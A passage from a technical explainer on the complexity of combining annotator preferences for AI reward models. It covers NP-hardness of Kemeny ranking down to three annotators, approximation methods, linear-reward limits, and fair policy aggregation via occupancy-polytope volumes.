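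$$\text{disagreements} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \min(n_{ij}, n_{ji}) + \sum_{\text{reversed majorities}} |n_{ij} - n_{ji}|.$$

The first sum is the same for all rankings, so only the second matters. We can draw each majority preference as an arrow from winner to loser, weighted by its margin. The Kemeny ranking is then the order in which the backward arrows have the smallest total weight, and finding it is the weighted minimum feedback arc set problem. Dividing every count by the number of annotators doesn't change the ranking, so the rule needs only the preference fractions $p_{ij}$.

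In the example, d loses to a, b and c, so it goes last. The other three form a cycle, so any ranking must reverse at least one of the cycle's arrows. The arrow with the lowest weight is c over a, with weight 1, and reversing it gives the Kemeny ranking a, b, c, d, which has 13 disagreements. None of the seven annotators holds this ranking. The Borda order b, a, c, d has 16 disagreements, because it reverses both a over b and c over a.

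Four responses with one main cycle are easy to rank by eye. With dozens of responses, thousands of cycles can overlap, and reversing one arrow may break many of them. Reversing whichever arrow adds the least disagreement in each cycle is therefore no longer a reliable way to find the ranking with the least disagreement overall.

### From a directed graph to a set of annotators

Solving the Kemeny problem through feedback arc sets shows that it is no harder than they are. A hardness proof has to go the other way, from an arbitrary directed graph to a set of annotators whose majorities reproduce it. David McGarvey found a simple method in 1953. For an arrow from a to b, let R be a list of all the other responses, and add two annotators with the rankings

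$$a,\; b,\; R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \text{ reversed},\; a,\; b.$$

The two annotators both prefer a to b, but they disagree on every other pair, so their preferences on those pairs cancel out. With four responses, their rankings could be a, b, c, d and d, c, a, b.

Repeating this for each arrow gives a margin of 2 on every pair that has an arrow and a tie on every pair that has none. If the graph has $m$ vertices and $E$ arrows, with at most one arrow between any two vertices, a ranking with $B$ backward arrows has exactly

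$$E\left(\frac{m(m-1)}{2} - 1\right) + 2B$$

disagreements with the $2E$ annotators. A fast algorithm for the Kemeny ranking would therefore also find the smallest possible $B$. Richard Karp had shown in 1972 that minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so the Kemeny problem is NP-hard too. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, published this result, in a paper whose abstract is about a different voting scheme that Lewis Carroll suggested.

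The proof needs 380 annotators for a graph on 20 responses with an arrow between every two. Later constructions use fewer, but Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) explain in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* why no fixed number is enough for every graph. Three annotators can rank 20 responses in about $1.4 \times 10^{55}$ ways, but there are $2^{190}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{57}$, possible majority patterns, so more than 99% of the patterns can't come from three annotators. In general, the number of annotators required grows like $m/\log m$, where $m$ is the number of responses.

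This leaves open whether a few annotators could produce a hard input. The question has some practical relevance because preference datasets often have only a few annotators per comparison.

### Two annotators, four, then seven

The problem is easy with two annotators. Each pair they order differently adds one disagreement however the combined ranking orders it, and each pair they order the same way adds none if the combined ranking matches them. Either annotator's own ranking is therefore optimal.

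*Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) proved that finding the ranking that disagrees least with the given rankings is NP-hard for four rankings and for every larger even number. The paper studied how to merge the results of several search engines, where there are few rankings and very many items. Its proof had a small error, which Therese Biedl, Franz Brandenburg and Xiaotie Deng corrected in 2009.

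Bachmeier and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Take any directed graph and put a new vertex in the middle of each arrow, so that a → b becomes a → e → b. A cycle that used the old arrow now uses both halves, so reversing one half breaks it, and the minimum number of backward arrows stays the same. Four annotators can produce the new graph:

1. For the first halves, group each original vertex with the midpoints of its outgoing arrows, and put the vertex at the head of its group. One annotator lists the groups in some order. Another reverses the order of the groups and the order of the midpoints inside each group, but keeps the original vertex at the head. The two agree only that each vertex is above its own midpoints.
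2. For the second halves, do the same with the midpoints of incoming arrows, and put the original vertex at the end of its group.

Adding two annotators with opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged, so if the problem is hard for some number of annotators, it is also hard for that number plus two.

Odd numbers of annotators were much harder to deal with because they can't tie, so every pair has an arrow. A graph like this is called a tournament. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen asked in 1992 whether minimum feedback arc set is still NP-hard on tournaments. Noga Alon and Vincent Conitzer separately proved in 2006 that it is. Conitzer's reduction starts from MAX SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that as many logical clauses as possible hold.

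Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven annotators can produce a slightly modified version of Conitzer's tournaments. They split the arrows into four sets. A separate pair of annotators can produce each of the first three sets, and one annotator can produce the fourth because it contains no cycle. This proves hardness for seven annotators, and hence for every larger odd number, but the cases of three and five annotators remained open.

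### A hard problem for three annotators

Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with three annotators. Independent proofs appeared in July 2026 in Peters (2026), *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi (2026), *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, 25 years after Dwork and colleagues raised the question. Both reduce from MAX CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two sides, L and R, so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each proof turns a graph into three rankings whose Kemeny ranking gives the best division.

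Peters represents each vertex of the graph by six blocks of responses, A to F. Each block holds $M$ responses, where $M$ is a very large number. The three annotators rank the blocks as follows:

| Annotator | Order of the blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A E F B C D |
| 2 | B D F A C E |
| 3 | C D E A B F |

In each pair of blocks, the alphabetically earlier one wins by two votes to one, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C by the same margin. The cycles D→A→B→D, E→B→C→E and F→C→D→F share no arrows, and any order of the blocks makes at least one arrow in each cycle point backward, so every order has at least three backward arrows. Only two of the 720 orders, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, have exactly three. The first represents putting the vertex in L, and the second represents putting it in R.

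One backward arrow between two blocks reverses $M^2$ pairs of responses, which outweighs everything else in the construction. An optimal ranking must therefore use one of the two orders for every vertex. It must also keep the vertices in numerical order, because annotators 1 and 3 list them that way (annotator 2 lists them in reverse).

Each edge of the graph adds two more responses, ℓ and r. Annotator 1 places them among the blocks of the edge's lower-numbered endpoint, annotator 3 places them among the blocks of the higher-numbered endpoint, and annotator 2 places them halfway between the two. Annotators 2 and 3 cancel out at the lower endpoint, so annotator 1 alone decides which blocks beat ℓ and r there, while annotator 3 decides at the higher endpoint.

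These placements make the cheapest position for ℓ depend on the division. At the lower endpoint, only block A beats ℓ. If the blocks are in the order ABCDEF, ℓ fits just after A without any error. If they are in the order DAEBFC, then D comes before A, and ℓ can't be both above D and below A, which costs $M$ reversed pairs. At the higher endpoint, ℓ loses to every block except F, with the same effect. So ℓ costs $M$ less if at least one endpoint is in L, and r costs $M$ less if at least one is in R. For an edge whose endpoints have numbers $d$ apart, the costs in units of $M$ are:

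| Sides of the two endpoints | Cost of ℓ | Cost of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in L | 3d + 2 | 3d + 1 | 6d + 3 |
| One in each | 3d + 2 | 3d | 6d + 2 |
| Both in R | 3d + 3 | 3d | 6d + 3 |

Every edge that crosses between the sides thus reduces the number of disagreements by $M$. The only other disagreements come from comparisons among the edge responses, and there are fewer than $M$ of those comparisons. The ranking with the fewest disagreements therefore cuts as many edges as possible.

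This reduction runs in polynomial time, but it produces enormous, artificial inputs. Peters sets $M$ to $1000(n+1)^4$ for a graph with $n$ vertices, so even a ten-vertex graph becomes more than 800 million responses. The theorem therefore has little relevance to a case as small as three people ranking twenty answers.

An AI system found the reduction. Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five annotators. In July 2026 he gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode of OpenAI's model that uses subagents heavily, the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and warned it against an approach he considered a dead end. After about six and three-quarter hours it produced a complicated proof for five annotators, with 26 blocks per vertex. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, made little progress on the case of three annotators but left notes and scripts. GPT-5.6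 Sol Ultra then used these and the proof for five to prove hardness for three in roughly four hours.

Peters says his mathematical contribution was mainly simplification, and he wrote the paper himself because he finds the models very bad at explaining their reasoning. With help from Claude models, he also formalised the proof that the reduction is correct in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem is only a few months old, but the Lean proof and Madarasi's separate proof leave little reason to doubt it.

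### Where the hardness begins

Madarasi also locates the boundary between easy and hard inputs by how lopsided the votes are. If more than two thirds of the annotators agree on each pair, the majorities can't form a cycle. In a cycle of three, the majorities' shares would add up to more than 2, but each annotator's ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences, so the shares can total at most 2. Ordering the responses by the number of pairwise contests they win then gives the only Kemeny ranking.

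Finding this ranking is easy when more than two thirds of the annotators agree on every pair, but NP-hard when the majority can be exactly two thirds. With five annotators, for example, it is easy if at least four agree on every pair, but can be hard if they split three to two on every pair. A developer can check whether the annotations meet the two-thirds condition by looking at each pair once, though contested prompts are the most likely to fail it.

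Related tasks are no easier. Checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, even with three annotators. A better ranking is a short proof that it isn't one, but there is no short proof in general that a ranking is Kemeny unless NP = coNP. Deciding whether a given response comes first in some Kemeny ranking may be even harder. It is as hard as any problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve by sending one batch of questions to an NP oracle. In the worst case, then, finding only the best response to a prompt is no easier than finding the whole ranking.

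Another variant minimises the number of disagreements with whichever annotator disagrees most with the ranking. Peters and Madarasi each show that this variant is also NP-hard for three annotators.

### Exact methods for small or agreeable inputs

An exact algorithm can find the ranking that disagrees least with the annotators without trying every ranking. The best ranking of a set of responses consists of some last response and the best ranking of the others, so the algorithm can work up from small sets to large ones and store each result. For 20 responses, this involves about a million sets and ten million steps, instead of $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings. For 40 responses, there are about a trillion sets, and storing the results becomes impractical.

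Other algorithms are fast when the annotators nearly agree. Karpinski and Schudy, in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, give one whose running time is polynomial in the number of responses except for a factor that depends on how much the optimal ranking disagrees with the annotators. Ali and Meila, in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, compared 104 algorithms and combinations of them, and found that practical difficulty falls into three regimes: strong consensus, weak consensus and no consensus. They propose a quick test for identifying the regime before choosing a method.

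### Approximating the Kemeny ranking

Some guarantees are easy to obtain. *Aggregating Inconsistent Information* (Ailon, Charikar and Newman, 2008) notes that the best of the annotators' own rankings has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. If we pick an annotator's ranking at random, its distance from any other annotator's ranking is at most its distance from the Kemeny ranking plus the Kemeny ranking's distance from the other annotator's. Summed over all annotators and averaged over the random choice, this bound is twice the optimal total, and the best annotator's ranking does at least as well as the average. In the seven-annotator example, the ranking a, b, d, c has 14 disagreements, compared with the optimal 13.

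Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved that sorting the responses by votes lost, fewest first, gives a ranking that disagrees with the annotators at most five times as much as the best ranking does. This sorting method is the weighted form of the in-degree rule that Nasipuri and colleagues use to remove cycles. The method gives the Borda order, so Bradley–Terry fitting has the same guarantee whenever it follows that order.

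The factor-of-5 guarantee is weak when annotators are closely divided. If three annotators split two to one on every pair of 100 responses, any ranking disagrees with one or two of them on each pair, so it has between 4,950 and 9,900 disagreements in total. Even the worst ranking is then within a factor of 2 of the best, so a bound of 5 rules out none of them. A factor of 5 is informative under a stricter measure that counts only the backward arrows, as the earlier bound for the in-degree rule did.

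In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy gave a much stronger guarantee with a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, it finds a ranking with at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the minimum number of disagreements in polynomial time. The running time rises steeply as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the result is consistent with the hardness theorems. In the example with 100 responses, guaranteeing the exact optimum would take an $\varepsilon$ of around 1/10,000. The scheme settles how well one can approximate the optimum in theory, but it is too slow for practical use.

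### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues take an approach closer to reward-model training. They give each response a number $r_i$ and replace the count of wrong comparisons with a smooth function that gradient descent can lower:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{(r_i - r_j)/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is near 0 when $i$ is far above $j$ and near 1 when $i$ is far below $j$. As the constant $\tau$ shrinks, the sum approaches the average number of disagreements per annotator. The fraction never exceeds 1, so a few large errors can't dominate the fit. The logistic loss keeps growing with the size of an error, and is about 50 on a comparison where the preferred response has a reward 50 below the other.

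Lanctot and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by majority, it receives the highest allowed rating at the global minimum. (The ratings need limits, 0 and 100 in most of their experiments, because the sum can otherwise keep falling as the ratings spread apart.) But the function isn't convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum instead. Another method searches for the global minimum systematically, but it can take exponential time and became numerically unstable with five or more alternatives.

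They tested gradient descent on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data from elections, sports and other sources. For the 865 sets with at most ten alternatives, they could also compute the Kemeny ranking and compare it with the ranking from gradient descent. They grouped these sets by number of alternatives and averaged the share of pairs that the two rankings ordered differently. The averages ranged from 0 to 0.043. The highest was for sets with six alternatives, where it amounts to about two thirds of one pair out of 15. With ten alternatives, the average difference was about one pair out of 45.

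For larger sets, the only check was whether an alternative that beat all the others was ranked first. This happened in 92% to 100% of cases in each size group up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases above that. The close match to the Kemeny ranking has therefore been shown only at sizes where the exact ranking could be computed anyway.

Lanctot and colleagues also ranked 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy from the results of 31,049 seven-player games. Their ranking misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each held-out game. Elo, a rating system that uses the same logistic model as Bradley–Terry, misordered 8.34, and guessing would misorder 10.5. The improvement is small, but the method could handle a dataset too large for several voting rules. They mention training language models only as future work, so the method's value for reward models is untested.

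### When the ranking must come from a linear reward

So far each response could have any reward. In the linear model of the previous section, response $i$ has reward $\theta \cdot \phi_i$, and the task is to find the $\theta$ that gets the fewest comparisons wrong. A given $\theta$ gets a preference for $i$ over $j$ right when $\theta \cdot (\phi_i - \phi_j) > 0$, which means that the point $\phi_i - \phi_j$ lies in the halfspace $\theta \cdot x > 0$. The best $\theta$ is the one whose halfspace contains the most of these points, so finding it is the problem of classifying points with as few errors as possible.

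A linear program finds a $\theta$ with no errors if one exists. If every $\theta$ makes some error, finding one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which follows from the result for three annotators. If each of the $m$ responses has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, then the reward of response $i$ is the $i$-th entry of $\theta$. Every ranking is therefore possible, and the best $\theta$ yields a Kemeny ranking.

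These features are artificial, but a linear reward can often produce every ranking with realistic features too. Nasipuri and colleagues show that this is possible when there are at most $k + 1$ responses with $k$ features each and the feature vectors are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on. Their experiments use 768 text features, so a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to 769 responses to a single prompt.

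The problem is easy when the number of features is small and fixed. With two features, $\theta$ is a direction in the plane, and turning it through a full circle swaps the order of each pair of responses twice. So $m$ responses can have at most $m(m-1)$ rankings, or 380 for 20 responses, and an algorithm can try them all. With $k$ features, the number of possible rankings grows as $m^{O(k)}$, so trying them all is impractical with hundreds of features.

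Even with only two responses per prompt, the problem remains hard for linear rewards. A reward that can take any form does best by siding with the majority on each prompt, but a linear reward has to use the same $\theta$ for all prompts, and the differences $\phi_i - \phi_j$ from many prompts can form any set of points. For such sets, Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that classifies 51% of the points correctly, even when some halfspace classifies 99% correctly. For any $\theta$, either $\theta$ or $-\theta$ gets at least half of the points right, barring ties, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than half on every input unless P = NP.

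Practical methods therefore minimise a substitute for the error count, such as the logistic loss or the penalty that Nasipuri and colleagues add to their linear program. In simulations with 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features, the linear program with this penalty reversed fewer majority preferences than linear Bradley–Terry fitting did, and the gap widened as the annotators disagreed more.

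## What can be computed when each person's reward function is already known?

A developer who has already learned a reward function for each person, or each group of users, may need a single policy to serve them all. Choosing that policy is often easier than finding a Kemeny ranking, because a policy can mix responses in any proportion. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study which ways of choosing the policy are computable.

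The task is modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of moving to each state after each action. For a chatbot, the state could be the conversation so far and the action could be the next response. The states, actions and probabilities are the same for everyone, but person $i$ has their own reward $R_i(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$.

### The occupancy polytope

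Let $d(s,a)$ be the long-run share of steps on which a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. A set of such frequencies is achievable exactly when

$$d(s,a) \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_a d(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s',a',s)\, d(s',a') \ \text{ for every state } s,$$

where $P(s',a',s)$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. The last condition says that the policy enters each state as often as it is in it. All the conditions are linear, so the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. (The linear ordering polytope is a different object, made of preference fractions.) *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same structure for the case where later steps count for less.

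With a single prompt, $d$ is the probability of each response. If there are three responses, the possible values of $d$ form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response.

Person $i$'s expected reward is linear on the polytope:

$$J_i(d) = \sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\, d(s,a).$$

Any point in the polytope also gives a policy, since dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ there. An algorithm can therefore solve for the frequencies instead of searching through the policies, which is a much smaller problem. One test problem of Alamdari and colleagues, with 243 states and 6 actions, has about $10^{189}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state, but only 1,458 frequencies.

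### Maximising the sum, the minimum or the product

Maximising the sum of everyone's expected rewards is a linear program, because the sum of linear functions is linear. Maximising the expected reward of the worst-off person is also a linear program. We add a variable $t$, require $J_i(d) \geq t$ for every person $i$, and maximise $t$.

The product of the rewards is not linear, but its logarithm is the sum of the terms $\log J_i(d)$. Each term is concave, so standard methods can approximate the best policy in polynomial time, as they can with a convex loss. (The rewards must not be negative for this rule to make sense.)

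*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies this to a group that wants a joint statement. With $n$ people and $m$ candidate statements, it uses the Frank–Wolfe method to find the best probabilities for the statements, repeatedly shifting probability towards the statement that currently raises the objective fastest. Once each person's value for each statement is known, this takes on the order of $nm/\varepsilon$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. A language model can then write the statement one token at a time, choosing each token in proportion to the total probability of the statements that continue with that token.

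Averaging rewards over runs and then multiplying them across people can give a different result from multiplying first. Suppose a policy tosses a coin at the start of a run, then gives one person a reward of 1 and the other 0. Each person's expected reward is 1/2, so the product of the expected rewards is 1/4. But one person gets nothing in every run, so the expected product is 0. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising the expected geometric mean of people's rewards is intractable, even approximately and even when a table can list every state and action. A developer who wants each run to be fair therefore faces a much harder problem than one who wants fairness on average.

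Linear programs with one variable for every state and action also become impractical when there are too many states to list. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) instead uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as an oracle. A learner repeatedly finds a policy, and a regulator responds to any group whose reward is below a required minimum. In a small test, the policy with the highest total reward stayed with one group forever. The method quickly found a mixture of policies that met the minimum for every group, though with a lower total reward.

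### Why the scale of each reward matters

These methods use the exact numbers in each reward function, but people's choices don't fully determine those numbers. If we multiply $R_i$ by a positive number and add a constant, every policy's expected reward changes in the same way, because the frequencies sum to 1. Person $i$ still prefers the same policies, so we can't tell from their choices between policies which version is right.

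A Bradley–Terry fit does not settle the scale, because it measures rewards relative to the noise in a person's answers. Someone who chooses a over b nine times in ten gets a larger reward gap than someone who does so two times in three, but the second person may care just as much and answer less consistently. The fit also uses only differences between rewards, so it does not determine the additive constant.

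An example with two people and three responses shows why this matters:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's reward | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 2's reward | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The sums are 10, 12 and 10, so the policy with the largest sum always gives b. If we double person 2's rewards, the sums become 10, 18 and 20, and the policy switches to c, although neither person's preferences have changed. The other rules are sensitive in different ways:

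| Quantity maximised | Original rewards | Person 2's rewards doubled | 10 added to person 2's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | always b | always c | always b |
| Minimum | always b | a with probability 3/8, otherwise b | always a |
| Product | always b | always b | a with probability 7/12, otherwise b |

Doubling person 2's rewards moves the policy that maximizes the sum of rewards towards person 2's favourite response. It moves the policy that maximizes the minimum reward towards person 1's favourite, because person 2 now looks better off. The policy that maximizes the product stays the same, since the product doubles for every policy, but adding a constant to person 2's rewards can change it.

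One remedy is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst policy gets 0 and their best gets 1. This assumes everyone has the same amount at stake, and it makes the outcome depend on the worst response available. Suppose we add a response d, worth 0 to person 1 and −10 to person 2. After rescaling, the rewards for a sum to 1.5 and those for b to 1.4, so a replaces b as the top choice, even though nobody would choose d.

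### Voting by volume

Voting rules avoid the problem by using only the order in which each person ranks the policies. Ranking all the policies one by one is impossible, so Alamdari and colleagues measure how much of the occupancy polytope a person ranks below a given policy:

$$F_i(v) = \frac{\text{volume of the policies with } J_i \leq v}{\text{volume of the whole polytope}}.$$

$F_i(J_i(d))$ is the probability that person $i$ likes the chosen policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly from the polytope. Multiplying the person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant does not change this probability.

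In the example with a, b and c, the policies form a triangle. The policies that person 1 values exactly as much as b lie on a straight line from corner b to a point on the opposite side, 60% of the way from c to a. The part of the triangle on c's side of this line has 60% of the area, so person 1 ranks b above 60% of policies. By symmetry, so does person 2.

The 60% figure depends on b being worth 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. If b were worth 9, person 1 would still rank the responses a, b, c, but b would beat 90% of policies. Volume-based rules therefore don't require knowing the scale and the constant, but they still require the relative sizes of a person's reward gaps. A ranking of single responses doesn't contain these sizes, so a developer who has only comparisons must get them from the Bradley–Terry model or a similar assumption about noise.

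The algorithms call an oracle that computes volumes. Such an oracle is realistic in theory because Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the volume of a polytope as closely as desired.

### Quantile fairness and vetoes

A policy is $q$-quantile fair if every person ranks it above at least a share $q$ of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a $1/e$-quantile fair policy (about 37%) exists for any number of people, however much they disagree.

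The policy in the proof is the centroid, the average of all points in the polytope. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies they like exactly as much as the centroid form such a cut, so they prefer the centroid to at least $1/e$ of all policies.

With $\ell$ state–action pairs, the guarantee is slightly better, $((\ell-1)/\ell)^{\ell-1}$, and no larger share can be guaranteed in general. For example, suppose there are three responses and three people, and each person dislikes a different response and likes the other two equally. Any policy gives some response at least a third of the time, and the person who dislikes that response ranks the policy above at most $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$ of the others. In the published proof, each person instead likes a single response. The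 theorem still holds, but the proof's example needs those rewards reversed, because an even mixture beats 5/9 of policies for everyone under the published ones.

The centroid doesn't depend on anyone's reward function, and much better policies often exist. With the original two people, choosing a, b and c equally often beats 47% of policies for each of them, while always choosing b beats 60%. The algorithm uses binary search to find the best $q$. For each value of $q$, it computes the reward each person requires and uses a linear program to check whether any policy meets all the requirements. This takes polynomial time, apart from the calls to the volume oracle. The number of calls per person grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

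The proportional veto core is another fairness rule that is easy to compute. It lets any group containing a share $x$ of the people veto a share $x$ of the policies. For example, 60% of people can block the chosen policy if they all prefer the same set of policies to it and that set fills noticeably more than 40% of the polytope. To find a policy that no group can block, the algorithm goes through the $n$ people in turn and removes each person's least favourite remaining policies, about $1/n$ of the original volume each time. Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and colleagues developed this method earlier for federated learning, in which several parties train one model together.

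Both algorithms usually leave many acceptable policies. To choose among them, Alamdari and colleagues rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, then pick the policy with the largest sum. This ensures that no other policy is better for someone and worse for nobody, but making the final choice this way again requires assuming that everyone has equal stakes.

### Approval and plurality

Quantile fairness requires everyone to reach the same threshold. Under α-approval, a person approves a policy if it beats at least a share α of all policies, and the winner is the policy with the most approvals. For α up to $1/e$, the guarantee above means that some policy has everyone's approval, so the problem is easy. At higher thresholds, there may be no such policy, and finding the one with the most approvals can be hard.

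The extreme case, α = 1, is plurality voting, where each person approves only policies that are optimal for them. Alamdari and colleagues prove that even approximating the largest number of approvals a policy can receive is NP-hard. They use a reduction from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them.

The reduction from maximum independent set has one person for each vertex of a graph and one state for each edge. In an edge's state, the policy chooses one of the edge's two endpoints, and the corresponding person gets a reward of 1. The process visits all states equally often, whatever the policy does. A policy is therefore optimal for a person only if it chooses their vertex at every edge that touches it. Two people joined by an edge can't both be satisfied, because the policy can choose only one of them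 in that edge's state. People without an edge between them never conflict, so the largest group that one policy can fully satisfy corresponds to the largest independent set.

Johan Håstad showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an independent set at least $1/n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ times the maximum size in a graph with $n$ vertices, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The same limit applies to plurality, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the largest possible number of approvals on every input.

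For α above 7/8, finding the winner is still NP-hard. The proof reduces from MAX-2SAT, the problem of setting variables true or false to satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each clause has the form "this or that". Each variable becomes a state with two actions, true and false, so a policy gives each variable a probability of being true. A clause such as "$x$ or $y$" becomes three people, one for each way to satisfy it: both true, only $x$ true, or only $y$ true. Each person's reward is the probability that $x$ has the value they want plus the probability that $y$ does.

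This reward runs from 0 to 2. For a random policy, it is the sum of two independent uniform numbers, which exceeds 3/2 with probability 1/8. A person with α above 7/8 therefore approves only if their reward is above 3/2, which requires both probabilities to be above 1/2. Rounding every variable to its more likely value then satisfies the clause. At most one of a clause's three people can approve, since any two of them disagree about a variable. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the clause gives one of the three a reward of 2. So the largest number of approvals equals the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy.

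The 7/8 threshold comes from this construction. At lower thresholds, a person could approve a policy that always gives one variable the right value but gives the other the right value only half the time, so rounding could fail. For thresholds between $1/e$ and 7/8, Alamdari and colleagues neither prove hardness nor give a polynomial-time algorithm.

In practice, they use a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1:

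$$\text{maximise } \sum_i a_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(d) \geq a_i\, F_i^{-1}(\alpha), \quad a_i \in \{0,1\},$$

where $d$ lies in the occupancy polytope and $F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the reward that person $i$ requires. Setting $a_i$ to 1 means that the policy must win that person's approval. Solvers can take exponential time on such programs, but there is only one 0–1 variable per person. With ten people, we could even try all 1,024 possible sets of approvers and solve an ordinary linear program for each. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of people, and a developer with a few broad user groups can largely avoid it.

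### Borda count

The Borda score of a policy is the sum of $F_i(J_i(d))$ over all people. Computing Borda scores for a finite list of responses takes only additions, but finding the best policy in a polytope requires optimisation. Each $F_i$ is S-shaped, curving upwards at low rewards and flattening out at high ones, so their sum can have several local maxima. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the best policy is NP-hard, because maximising a sum of S-shaped functions over a convex region is NP-hard in general. But here the functions all come from the volumes of one polytope, which might make the problem easier. The question appears to be open as of October 2026.

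They have three partial results:

- If the best policy gives every person a reward in the range where their $F_i$ flattens out, the problem becomes concave, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximately optimal policy.
- A mixed-integer program can handle the general case by rounding each person's reward down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. It needs $1/\varepsilon$ variables per person, or 1,000 for ten people and steps of 0.01. Its policy scores at least as well as the best score computed from rounded rewards, but a small rounding error in a reward can be a large error in volume, so this doesn't guarantee a score within a factor of $1 - \varepsilon$ of the optimum.
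- A $q$-quantile fair policy has at least $q$ times the highest possible Borda score. Each of the $n$ people contributes at least $q$ to its score, and no policy can score more than $n$. The algorithm for quantile fairness therefore guarantees at least about 37% of the optimum, and more whenever it finds a higher $q$.

### From warehouses to language models

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses can be normal, risky or having an incident, and an inspector can visit at most one at a time. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when an incident occurs there. Each person's penalty includes a random scale factor.

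In the results below, the Gini index measures inequality between people's rewards, and a lower value means the rewards are more equal. The geometric mean is higher when people's rewards are high and no one's is far below the others'. Both measures use rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
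| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Minimum | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The volume-based rules do much better, but the comparison favours them. The sum and minimum rules used the raw rewards with their random scales, while the scores use rescaled rewards. Maximising the sum or minimum of the rescaled rewards would have been a stronger baseline, but the test doesn't include it. The Borda policy also comes from the concave method, so it may not be the best Borda policy overall.

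Every rule ran in under ten minutes. Estimating the volumes took up to two hours with 20 parallel processes because it required 500,000 random policies. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions needs better algorithms, and a language model has far more states than that.

*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* (2026) addresses the size problem with an algorithm that finds quantile-fair policies by calling an ordinary policy optimiser as an oracle. The algorithm does not depend directly on the number of states or actions. In tests, it was competitive with the earlier method on fairness and orders of magnitude faster.

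Volume is also a poor measure in large problems. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a prompt and a person values only one of them. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time beats 99.996% of all policies, because almost every policy gives it less often. The person would rank the policy near the top but get only 1% of the maximum possible reward.

Papernotes' unofficial summary, *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, describes a remedy in which the algorithm compares a policy only with mixtures of each person's best policy. If ten people each value a different response, the same policy beats only about 9% of these mixtures for that person, which much better reflects how little they get.

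## What is a calibrated mixture of reward functions, and how small can it be?

Developers usually have anonymous votes rather than anyone's full reward function. They can still look for a mixture whose members disagree with one another as often as the annotators do. Suppose a mixture contains reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. Its own preference fraction for $i$ over $j$ is the total weight of the functions that score $i$ higher:

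$$\hat p_{ij} = \sum_{\ell \,:\, r_\ell(i) > r_\ell(j)} w_\ell.$$

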